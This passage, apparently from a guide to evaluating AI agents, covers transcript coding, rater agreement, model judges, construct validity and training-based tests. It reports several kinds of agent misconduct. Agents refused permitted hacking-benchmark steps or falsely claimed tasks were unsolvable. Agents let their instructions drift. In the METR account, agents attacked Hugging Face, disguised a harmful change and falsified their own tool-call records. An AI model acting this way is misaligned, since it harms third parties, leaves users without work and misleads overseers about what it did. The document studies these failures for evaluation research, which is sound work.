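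Many transcripts also include reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. This reasoning may not reflect what caused the action, and Dubois and colleagues point to a body of research on such unfaithful explanations. If an agent writes "I'll format every file for consistency" and then changes the folder, the readers should code the statement and the action separately. To find out whether the missing rule caused the edit, the company would have to rerun the job with the rule put back into the summary.

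A *codebook* gives each code a definition, examples that do and don't fit, and a ruling on borderline cases. Dubois and colleagues developed one after agents did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. They read some low-scoring transcripts and found that agents had declined steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed refusals that were worded differently, so they defined four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal, in which the agent never attempts the task. When they later found agents that gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable, they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include them.

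A team can also start from someone else's codebook. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) annotated more than 1,600 transcripts of multi-agent LLM systems and identified 14 kinds of failure, in three groups. Reusing a codebook saves time and makes results easier to compare, but annotators working from a list may overlook anything that isn't on it.

The choice of transcripts limits what the codes can show. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) built its categories from runs that ended in a wrong answer, and it acknowledges that this leaves out problems in successful runs. A behaviour that appears in most failed runs may be just as common in successful ones. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend counting each code separately for successes and failures before claiming that it is related to the result.

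### How far two raters agree

Once the codebook exists, two people apply it to the same transcripts without consulting each other. If they often disagree, the definitions are too vague, or the behaviour is hard to recognize. In the folder example, both raters look for a broken opening instruction in the 50 transcripts:

| | B: broken | B: not broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: broken | 12 | 4 | 16 |
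| A: not broken | 4 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 16 | 34 | 50 |

They agree on 42 of the 50 transcripts, or 0.84. That looks high, but two raters who labelled transcripts at random would also agree fairly often, because most transcripts contain no violation. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Each rater reports a violation in 16 of 50 transcripts, a rate of 0.32. If their labels were unrelated, both would report one in 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.102 of cases, and neither would in 0.68 × 0.68 = 0.462. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.565. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the largest amount possible:

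κ = (0.84 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) ≈ 0.63

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Kappa depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. Suppose both raters had seen a violation in only one transcript and neither had in 41, and each had again flagged four that the other had not. They would still agree on 84% of the transcripts, but chance agreement would be 0.82 and kappa only 0.11. The low kappa is reasonable, since the raters would have agreed on just one of the nine transcripts that either of them flagged. Evaluators should publish the whole table, because kappa alone doesn't show how common the behaviour was.

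Fifty transcripts is also a small sample. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the company's kappa runs from about 0.40 to 0.87, so agreement between the raters could be rather poor or very good.

Published values for agent transcripts vary about as widely. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software backgrounds practised on reference examples and then labelled failures in multi-agent systems. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters, was 0.62 for the main category of failure and 0.81 for the type of step at which it occurred. All three picked the same step in 73.88% of cases. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached only 0.398 on whether agents had "grounded" their work. Typical failures of grounding include stating a count without confirming it. Expertise evidently doesn't guarantee agreement when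 the category leaves a lot to interpretation.

The eight transcripts on which the company's raters disagree are the most useful to reread. Perhaps only rater A counted changes made by the formatting program, and only rater B counted edits that the agent later undid. The company has to decide whether either kind of change breaks the rule, which depends on why it wanted the folder left alone. Even a temporary change matters if the files are evidence in a lawsuit, but it may not if the company only wants to ship working software. The raters then rewrite the definitions and try them on new transcripts, because they remember the old ones.

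To settle the remaining disagreements, three experts in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) marked the labels they were unsure of, discussed those until they agreed, and then checked one another's work. In *Repair or Resample?*, a fourth annotator could overrule the other three. Both procedures give a single label per case, but the team should calculate kappa from the labels assigned before the discussion, as *Repair or Resample?* did. Raters can agree and still be wrong, for example if they all trust the agent's closing message.

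### Handing the codebook to a model

People can't read every transcript from a large evaluation, so the next step is to automate the labels that people can apply consistently. A short program can detect any change to a protected file. A label such as "gives up and claims the task is impossible" usually needs a language model that reads the transcript and applies the codebook. Dubois and colleagues advise asking the model to give an explanation before its label and to include the passage that supports the label, because models sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.

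The team then compares the model's labels with human ones, ideally on transcripts that nobody used to write the codebook. *Precision* is the share of flagged transcripts that contain the behaviour. *Recall* is the share of transcripts with the behaviour that the model flags. For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), researchers had a model search the transcripts of many agents and checked a sample of its flags by hand. That measures precision but not recall, because measuring recall also requires people to read transcripts that the model didn't flag.

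On 400 samples, the refusal detector built by Dubois and colleagues distinguished refusals from non-refusals with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.998. It chose the correct label out of four 99.0% of the time. One researcher supplied the correct labels, because the team considered refusal fairly objective, so the figures measure how closely the model matched that researcher's use of the codebook. For more subjective codes, Dubois and colleagues call for several human raters. The four experts in *The Collaboration Tax* disagreed so often that a model matching one of them perfectly would still have often disagreed with the other three.

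### Judging finished work

For some tasks, the quality of the result matters more than any single behaviour, and no program can check that quality. Kirgis, Kapoor and several of the same colleagues studied such a task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. They asked researchers who had worked on the originals to grade the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and additional money for computing.

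The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They praised the literature reviews and found the initial hypotheses similar to their own, but objected that the agents had drawn sweeping conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Before the experiment, the team had asked collaborators for predictions, and nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors they couldn't resolve. The agents completed all the engineering, apart from one bug in the harness that people had to fix. A checklist based on those predictions would have focused on engineering rather than on how the agents drew conclusions from their data.

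The researchers also read the transcripts and found a real counterpart to the folder example, which they call *instruction drift*. Both final papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit. One agent never used a paid reviewing tool it had been told to use. Both agents acknowledged rules on how long to explore and later cut exploration short, but this is a less clear violation because the set-up let a subordinate agent waive the minimum time.

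Kirgis and colleagues attribute the drift to information lost when the harness condenses the agent's history. That is plausible, but a bug also restarted one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and the agent lost some of its history each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts mattered much, because both agents failed in similar ways. As in the folder example, a reader can't tell from the page overrun alone whether the limit was still in the prompt.

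*Expert judgement* like this can catch faults that nobody listed beforehand, and these graders had spent months on the same questions. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The study has only five runs, two of them pilots that the outside graders never saw. Each paper has only one set of scores, so agreement between graders can't be calculated. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed, and they say that this could have affected the design and the interpretation. The coauthors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or were stuck on an early idea, which casts more doubt on any explanation of why the papers were poor than on the verdict itself.

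Blind review removes some of these biases but is noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments from 2014 and 2021 in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

In a *pairwise preference*, the rater only says which of two results is better. This is often easier than choosing a number, but it doesn't show how good either result is. Comparing the two rejected papers would have produced a winner, though neither was good enough to publish. Raters may also favour a result because of the order in which they see the two, and Dubois and colleagues consider this bias hard to correct for.

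A *rubric* splits the judgement into several criteria, each with its own scale. The graders in the research study gave one paper 1 out of 4 for clarity and 3 out of 4 for originality, a difference that can't be seen in its overall score of 2. A rubric only helps if raters judge each criterion separately, but a general impression may lead them to give similar marks on all of them, which is called the halo effect. They may also overlook a serious fault because no criterion mentions it.

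Both problems affect *model judges*, language models that evaluate the work of other models. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six models score the answers in 1,056 pairs, each with a known better answer. Without any help, the models picked the better answer in 67% to 74% of the pairs. Near-ties counted as errors, so not every error was a preference for the worse answer. A reference answer raised accuracy by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. The effect of a rubric ranged from −0.3 to +3.3 points, so writing one doesn't guarantee a better judge. When Li and colleagues rewrote weak answers to exploit the reference, for instance by copying its style, the extra material could make the judges less accurate than they were without it. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

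The research study provides a more recent comparison of model reviewers with human experts. Its agents could ask other models to review their drafts. Those reviewers raised many of the same objections as the experts but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents' own reviewer mostly returned "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright, and one external tool recommended accepting early drafts. The study can't show whether the stricter reviewers could have recognized a good paper, because both papers were bad and a model that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

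### Reading transcripts at scale

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of what can go wrong when researchers examine such records.

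The first problem was how the transcripts were selected. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators sampled random messages between agents and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. The selected set held only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI then ran a simpler and broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. Anyone working with transcripts selected by someone else could use this check.

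Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. These agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators took some time to catch such errors and expect that others remain. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no human team could have read so much in the days available.

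The model readers also had a version of the projection problem, often adopting the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent submitted a harmful change under a harmless description, and the model reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR worries that the anecdotes its analysis agents selected make the behaviour look too innocent, or the coordination too impressive.

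The investigators changed their categories as they went along. They had a model search all the transcripts for particular behaviours, including deception, but the first search for deception missed agents that had falsified entries in their own records. The investigators noticed this in follow-up work, added a dedicated search, and found at least 96 cases. A grader that trusts the record of a tool call can therefore be wrong about what the agent ran. All the falsified entries they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones.

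Readers of the published account have to trust the investigators' choice of quotations. The private version had over 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. Even without that limit, a quotation shows only that something happened at least once. Dubois and colleagues recommend using examples to illustrate a finding and basing the conclusion on counts across all transcripts. For rare and serious behaviour, though, a few confirmed cases may be enough for a developer to act.

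### From sensation to a scale

The inventors of the thermometer had to turn an impression into a number, as the philosopher Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). People could feel that one thing was hotter than another, but touch is unreliable because lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. Early thermometers were more consistent than touch, but their numbers had no shared meaning. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each workman marked his instruments by his own standard (quoted in NYU's lecture notes on Chang's book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*).

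A shared temperature scale needed fixed points, which are events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the boiling of water. The Roots of Progress' review of the book *Inventing Temperature* raises the problem of how anyone could verify that a temperature was constant before there was a thermometer.

Even with fixed points, it wasn't clear how to divide the space between them, because air, mercury and alcohol expand differently. Jean-André De Luc, in work published in 1772, mixed hot and cold water in known proportions and compared each thermometer's reading with the calculated temperature. The NYU notes reproduce his figures for mercury, which stood at 38.6 when the calculated temperature was 40, on a scale from 0 for melting ice to 80 for boiling water. The test works only if the same amount of heat always warms water by the same number of degrees, and nobody could check that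 without a thermometer they already trusted.

Chang calls the solution *epistemic iteration*. Scientists start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. They accepted early thermometers partly because the readings broadly agreed with touch. Once thermometers proved more consistent, people could trust them over touch.

Evaluators can proceed in the same way. The company's readers start with the impression that some agents disregard the opening rule. They agree on a few transcripts with an obvious violation and a few with none. These serve as fixed points for new raters and for software. Evaluators can trust a program that compares the folder at every step once it gives the right result on these clear cases. They can then use it to correct a reader who overlooked a change on page 300. Teams that each write their own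 codebook and never exchange transcripts have the same problem as Halley's workmen.

The analogy may fail because temperature is a single quantity, and a behaviour need not be. Mercury and alcohol thermometers differ by a few degrees, but over their ordinary range they rank objects in the same order. Suppose one agent always leaves the folder alone but stops sending the hourly progress reports that the first message also asked for, while another sends every report but edits the folder. Neither is more obedient until someone decides how much each rule matters. In the research study, the term "instruction drift" likewise covers both an overlong paper and an unused reviewing tool, which may have had unrelated causes.

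As with the attention tasks in Google DeepMind's framework, the company can check whether agents that do well on one rule also do well on the others. If they don't, it should report a separate count for each rule.

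## Defining what is to be measured

The company in the folder example can count edits to one folder without defining obedience. It needs a definition once it wants to use those counts to infer how the agent will treat rules the company hasn't tested, such as an opening instruction never to email customers. The count then serves as a measure of a wider tendency, which the company has to specify.

Evaluators can draw constructs from human psychology. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) derive 14 domains and 91 subskills this way, leaving out abilities with no counterpart in a model's behaviour, such as fine motor control. Evaluators can also start from behaviour they have observed in models, from patterns in the scores of many models, or from what an agent has to do during a long task.

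### Starting from observed behaviour

Some language models can identify the author of a text from the text alone. Intelligence tests for people don't measure this ability, so an evaluator who only adapted human tests would miss it. The evaluator would also miss *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of facts about itself and its circumstances, such as that it is a language model or that the current conversation is probably a test.

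A model can name the author of a text in several ways, so this observation alone doesn't define a construct. The model may have seen a famous essay in pretraining. If the text is unpublished, the model may still have guessed from the subject, because only a few people write about it. An evaluator who wants to measure recognition of style has to say so in the definition, and then use unpublished texts on subjects that many of the candidate authors write about. Similarly, a developer can train a model to state its own name, so a correct answer is little evidence that the model can distinguish a test from real use. Evaluators should treat these two abilities as separate constructs until someone shows that models good at one are also good at the other.

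The name of a construct can also mislead, because people may assume that two things are the same when they share a name. Psychologists call this the *jingle fallacy*. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, describes an experiment with false-belief tasks, which test whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. GPT-4's accuracy on one version fell from 97.5% to 0% when the story put an object on a box instead of in it. Psychologists call the human ability behind these tasks "theory of mind", but that would have been a poor name for whatever produced GPT-4's answers. Lin advises researchers who adapt a human construct to keep its theoretical core, remove wording that only makes sense for people, tie it to observable output and give it a cautious name.

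### Starting from scores across many models

Researchers can apply factor analysis, the method psychologists use to find the traits behind questionnaire answers, by treating each model as a respondent and each benchmark as an item. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the equation for several factors at once:

x = Lf + e

Here x lists one model's benchmark scores, f lists its levels on the factors, L contains the loadings, and e contains errors specific to single benchmarks, such as those caused by a confusing answer format. The researcher names each factor based on which benchmarks load on it.

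If a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with a geography quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, we have no reason to interpret its scores as a measure of mathematical reasoning rather than of general benchmark performance.

An early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors in the scores of 29 models, which were interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Larger studies have mostly found one dominant factor. One factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), and for 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). In people, one factor usually accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer,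 2026).

Such a factor doesn't have to correspond to a single ability inside the models. Krakauer points out that newer models tend to be better than older ones at everything, and that developers train on overlapping collections of text and optimize for the same well-known benchmarks. Each of these would make scores rise together. The factor's share of the variation may also change as training methods change. In Krakauer's data it was 92% for eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% for four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release models specialized in reasoning. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a change.

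A more specific objection is that the common factor may only reflect how much computation developers used for training. Kearns examined a version of this objection with 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and their scores on 19 sets of multiple-choice problems. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation the problem sets shared, and a model's number of parameters explained 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences the factors and scores follow an S-shaped curve that flattens near the chance level and near 100%. The dominant factor disappeared, and three smaller ones explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor is "best explained as a proxy for model scale".

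The results don't quite support that. Kearns also fitted the S-shaped curve without using size and got nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve itself seems to have removed the dominant factor. When Kearns subtracted the part of each score that size predicts, the average correlation between problem sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so parameter count left a good deal of the correlation unexplained. Computation could still explain the rest, because it also depends on how much text developers train a model on, and Kearns only had parameter counts. Better training data could produce the same pattern.

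The common factor, whatever it is, can't serve as the construct for the folder example, because factor analysis only finds differences that show up in the scores, and a benchmark of multiple-choice problems contains no opening instruction for an agent to forget.

### Starting from what an agent must do

In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) start from the parts that engineers usually build into an agent and define five criteria. Four of these each describe how well the agent uses one part. The fifth, metacognitive monitoring, describes a supervising layer that they think most current agents lack.

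| Criterion | Part of the agent | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context sensitivity | Control flow | Behaviour changes with relevant context and ignores irrelevant changes | Running the full routine on a trivial request |
| Temporal continuity | Memory | The agent keeps a consistent record of the job and updates it | Undoing its own earlier edit without noticing |
| Multimodal coordination | Tools | Combining sources or tools works better than the best single one | Fetching data, then writing code that ignores its structure |
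| Adaptive interaction | Planning | Strategy changes after feedback during the run | Repeating an approach that has just failed |
| Metacognitive monitoring | Usually missing | The agent estimates what it doesn't know and acts on the estimate | Identifying a weakness but ignoring it when choosing what to do |

Upreti and colleagues score each of five criteria from 0 to 1 and report the scores separately, because two agents that complete the same number of tasks may fail for different reasons. A low score isn't always bad, since a program that summarizes one document in a single call needs little memory or planning.

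One proposal is to measure the criteria by *perturbation*, which means running a task, changing one thing, and running it again. To test temporal continuity, evaluators can vary the distance between a piece of information and the point where the agent needs it, lengthen the task until it no longer fits in the context window (the most text the model can take in at once), or insert a fact that contradicts something the agent will see later.

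In the folder example, the base run could have the protection rule in message 1 and a request to tidy up the project's formatting in message 20. In other runs, the same request comes at message 100, at message 400, or so late that the harness has to summarize the history first. The evaluators calculate how often the agent follows the rule at each distance. If the share falls from 98% at message 20 to 80% at message 400, they can attribute the fall to the distance, provided that the extra messages changed nothing else that matters. In another run, an early message describes the protected folder as empty, and a later listing shows forty files in it. A consistent agent should notice the contradiction.

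So far this is only a proposal. Upreti and colleagues give a few profiles of typical agents but call them illustrative estimates, and they leave the benchmark to future work. They do make a falsifiable prediction that agents with the same overall score will have different profiles, and that the differences will predict how the agents fail in real use.

The criteria overlap, which is one reason for doubt. In a hypothetical example, a coding agent fixes a bug, runs the test, gets a different error and accidentally restores the original bug while editing the file again. Upreti and colleagues count this as a failure of both memory and planning. If most failures lower several scores at once, five scores won't be much more informative than one. Evaluators also can't tell from a low temporal continuity score whether the agent stored a rule badly or stored it well but didn't retrieve it. Upreti and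 colleagues say evaluators need the record of the run to tell the difference.

### Ability and propensity

The folder evaluation measures a *propensity*, which is what the agent tends to do when it could act either way. It doesn't measure ability, because almost any agent can leave a folder alone. More ability generally means more success, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. An agent that gives too little weight to its initial instructions edits the folder, while one that gives them too much might refuse to edit it even after the user has lifted the rule.

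Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn this difference into a formula. They begin with a standard equation for ability:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a determines how steeply the chance of success rises around b. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and it keeps rising with ability. For a propensity, they replace the single difficulty with an *ideal band* from l to u, and multiply two such curves, one rising at the lower limit and one falling at the upper limit:

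P(success) = A · σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ))

θ is now the strength of the propensity. With r as half the width of the band, a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 makes the sides steeper when the band is narrow, and A = 1/σ(a′r)² makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle. At the limits it is close to one half.

One of the paper's examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average value, $15. On a scale of risk aversion, the paper puts the ideal band for this question between −3 and 1, because an extremely reckless model would choose the 1% chance of $500 and even a slightly cautious one would take the certain $10. With *a* set to 1, the formula gives a probability of choosing correctly of 1 for a model at −1, about 0.54 for a model at either limit of the band, and 0.04 for a very cautious model at 3.

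The researchers estimate a model's propensity, θ, by giving it many questions with different bands and finding the value of θ that makes its pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. They wrote about 250 easy multiple-choice questions for each of four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 assigned the bands, following written definitions of each level.

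They then tested 12 models without special instructions and with seven system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation). The prompts ranged from an extreme bias in one direction to an extreme bias in the other. If the method works, the measured value should follow the instructed one. The correlation between the two was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Extraversion was the exception, with only four of the 12 models reaching that level. Without instructions, the models differed a lot. Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 on risk aversion, which is extremely risk-seeking, and DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B scored 1.10.

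The researchers also tested whether propensities help predict success on other tasks. For each model, they trained a classifier to predict which of 360 questions the model would get right. Half of the questions had no answer in the accompanying text. Classifiers that used only the abilities each question demands had an average AUC of about 0.68. Adding the ideal band for the propensity to answer beyond one's knowledge raised this by slightly less than 0.02. In a test on six existing benchmarks, adding bands for three propensities raised the AUC by 0.019 when the classifier predicted results on a benchmark it hadn't seen. This gain was statistically significant and appeared in 10 of 12 models, but it fell to 0.0015 when the training data included questions from the same benchmarks.

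These gains are small and come from describing the questions better. The classifiers took properties of the questions as inputs, not the θ the researchers estimated for each model, so the experiment doesn't directly show that a model's measured propensity predicts its behavior elsewhere. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents on long jobs but haven't tested such agents.

### A model, a role or a whole system

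The seven system prompts also show that θ describes a model in a particular role, since the same model gambled cautiously or recklessly depending on its instructions. A value measured without a system prompt describes the default role, which may differ from the one a company gives its agent.

An agent's harness also matters. Upreti and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same model performed differently on software tasks when researchers changed the interface it worked through, and they recommend evaluating the whole system. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, similarly propose that each behavioural profile apply only to a stated version and field of use.

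The right unit depends on the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company's harness keeps the protection rule in 80% of its summaries. The agent leaves the folder alone in 99% of runs when the rule is in its prompt and in 60% when it isn't, because many jobs give it little reason to go there. The system as a whole then obeys in

0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.912

or about 91% of runs. A perfectly obedient model would only raise this to 92%, while a harness that always kept the rule would raise it to 99%. If the company wants to know whether to let the agent run overnight, it needs the 91%. If it is choosing between models, the 99% is more relevant, because it leaves out the errors of the harness.

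Lin asks researchers to choose the unit of analysis before the experiment. This choice also determines how much data they have. A thousand runs of one agent can give a precise estimate for that agent, but they count as only one case for a claim about agents in general.

### The nomological network

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how researchers can give meaning to a construct, something they can't observe. They do this with a *nomological network*, a set of lawlike statements that link the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Anxiety, for example, might rise before an exam, fall after a sedative and make people worse at difficult tasks. A questionnaire gains credibility as a measure of anxiety when its scores follow these patterns. If they don't, the questionnaire may be bad, the theory of anxiety may be wrong, or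 the experiment may have had a flaw.

How much of a network evaluators need depends on the claim. Lin requires little more than reliability and accuracy from a researcher who uses a model as a tool, for instance to sort texts. A claim that a model has a stable behavioural pattern also needs evidence about how its scores relate to other measures, and a claim that it works like a human mind needs experiments on its internal mechanisms. The company's claim is about a behavioural pattern. It could write this definition:

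*Late adherence* is an agent's tendency to keep following an instruction from the first message it receives when the task later gives it a reason to break that instruction and nobody has withdrawn it. The definition applies to an agent with a fixed model, harness and system prompt. Any action that breaks the instruction counts as a violation, even if the agent later undoes it or a program the agent started carried it out.

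The definition settles the cases on which the company's two raters disagreed. It also excludes jobs that give the agent no reason to touch the folder. Since it covers the whole system, a rule that disappears from the summary counts against the agent. The company should still record whether the rule was in the prompt, because two of the three predictions below depend on it.

**Distance.** If the rule stays in the prompt word for word, the agent will break it more often when the same formatting request comes at message 400 than at message 20. Equal rates would suggest that the agent has a general problem with the rule. The company could then drop "late" from the name and run much shorter tests.

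Repeating the rule just before the late request will reduce the violation rate to about its level at message 20. If the reminder makes no difference, the agent probably hasn't lost track of the rule, but it may not know that the formatting program changes every folder.

Agents that still follow the folder rule late in a job will also tend to follow other rules given at the start, such as sending a progress report every hour. This correlation will be stronger than the one between following the folder rule and completing the programming work. If it isn't, the folder score may mostly reflect general competence, or the rules may have too little in common to be treated as measures of the same trait.

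The company can check the distance and reminder predictions with a single agent, but it needs many agents to compare correlations. A handful of agents built on the same model would be weak evidence because, like thousands of near-identical models on a leaderboard, they would not be independent of one another.

A failed prediction alone wouldn't show which part of the network is wrong. If the agent breaks the rule equally often at messages 20 and 400, distance may not matter, or the late request may have given the agent less reason to break the rule because the agent had already formatted most of the files. The company would have to rule out the second explanation before changing the definition.

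## Tasks built from knowledge of how the model was trained

The company's predictions about late adherence came from general ideas about how an agent might lose track of a rule. Evaluators can also make predictions from how a model was trained, much as biologists make predictions about animals from the problems they have to solve. Clark's nutcrackers are birds that bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, so they should remember places well. In experiments, they do better on spatial memory tasks than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds.

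McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Embers of Autoregression* to explain how they choose tests for language models. They start with the problem developers train a model to solve, which in pretraining is predicting the next token of internet text, and look for tasks where that training should cause errors.

### What a next-token predictor should find hard

McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better on tasks that are common in internet text than on rare ones. They also expected higher accuracy when the correct answer is a probable piece of text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is. They expected these effects even for tasks with a fixed procedure and one right answer, where probability should be irrelevant. Because they claimed only that one task is harder for a model than another, they could use simple prompts as long as both tasks used the same kind.

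Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". People on internet forums often hide spoilers with a shift of 13, known as rot-13. A person who can undo a shift of 13 by counting back through the alphabet can also undo a shift of 2. But a model has had far more training on rot-13, which is about 60 times as common in internet text as rot-2.

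The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, encoded them in a shift cipher with each of the 25 possible shifts, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode them. The prompt always named the shift and gave an example. In C4, a large public collection of web text, the most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded fewer than 3% with any other shift. Difficulty can't explain this, because a shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3, and GPT-4 decoded only 2% of the sentences with a shift of 2.

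Contrary to what frequency would predict, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with rot-13, which is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents than C4 does. Evaluators who predict scores from frequencies often have this problem, since they usually can't search the real training data and have to use a public collection instead.

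The researchers found the same pattern in other pairs of tasks. These are some of GPT-4's results:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rarer version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form a word from a list of words | Join the first letters | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Calculate a function | 9/5 · x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | 7/5 · x + 31 | 0% |
| Translate into a secret language | Pig Latin | 39% | An invented variant with a different ending | 13% |
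| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

To test whether sorting backwards is simply harder, the researchers also had GPT-4 sort numbers. Alphabetical order is mentioned in C4 about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. GPT-4's accuracy was 82% for ascending numbers and 80% for descending ones, so sorting backwards didn't lower its accuracy much when both directions were common.

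The researchers varied the probability of the answer by using the original sentences, versions in which a smaller language model had replaced some words with improbable ones, and shuffled versions that made no sense. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was probable and 13% when it was improbable. It reversed lists of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was probable and 53% when it was improbable. The probability of the input mattered less. GPT-4 *encoded* 21% of probable sentences correctly and 11% of improbable ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

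### Why probability matters when there is one right answer

A coded message has only one solution, so it may seem odd that the model's accuracy depends on how common that solution is. McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right, the *likelihood*, measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message. The second, the *prior*, is how probable the answer is as text, regardless of the message. If a model decoded perfectly, every wrong answer would have zero likelihood and the prior would make no difference. A real model is unlikely to rule out every wrong answer completely, so the prior affects which answer it gives.

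In one of the paper's examples, the message contained the unusual name "Annathon", and GPT-4 wrote "Annabeth". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coded letters favour the rare correct name by 10 to 1, but that the wrong name is 50 times as common in text. The odds for the correct name are then

(10 / 1) × (1 / 50) = 1 / 5

The wrong name is five times as probable as the correct one, even though the message itself favoured the correct one. If there are no other candidates, the correct name has a probability of one in six. McCoy and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which means the more probable name is always chosen, so the model would have made this error every time.

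If the model had practised the cipher more, the coded letters might favour the correct name by 1,000 to 1, and the odds for that name would be 20 to 1 after including the prior. The effect of the prior should therefore fade as a model gets better at a task, and last longest on hard examples. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem that pretraining poses and the errors to expect from a system trained to solve it. They don't claim that a model calculates a likelihood and a prior internally.

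### The same tests on a reasoning model

In 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write a chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of their tests on a preview version. Task frequency no longer had much effect on the scores. For example, o1 joined first letters with 100% accuracy and second letters with 99.9% accuracy.

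Scores this close to 100% can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also decoded improbable sentences better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, but decoded highly probable sentences about equally well with either shift, which fits the Bayesian explanation.

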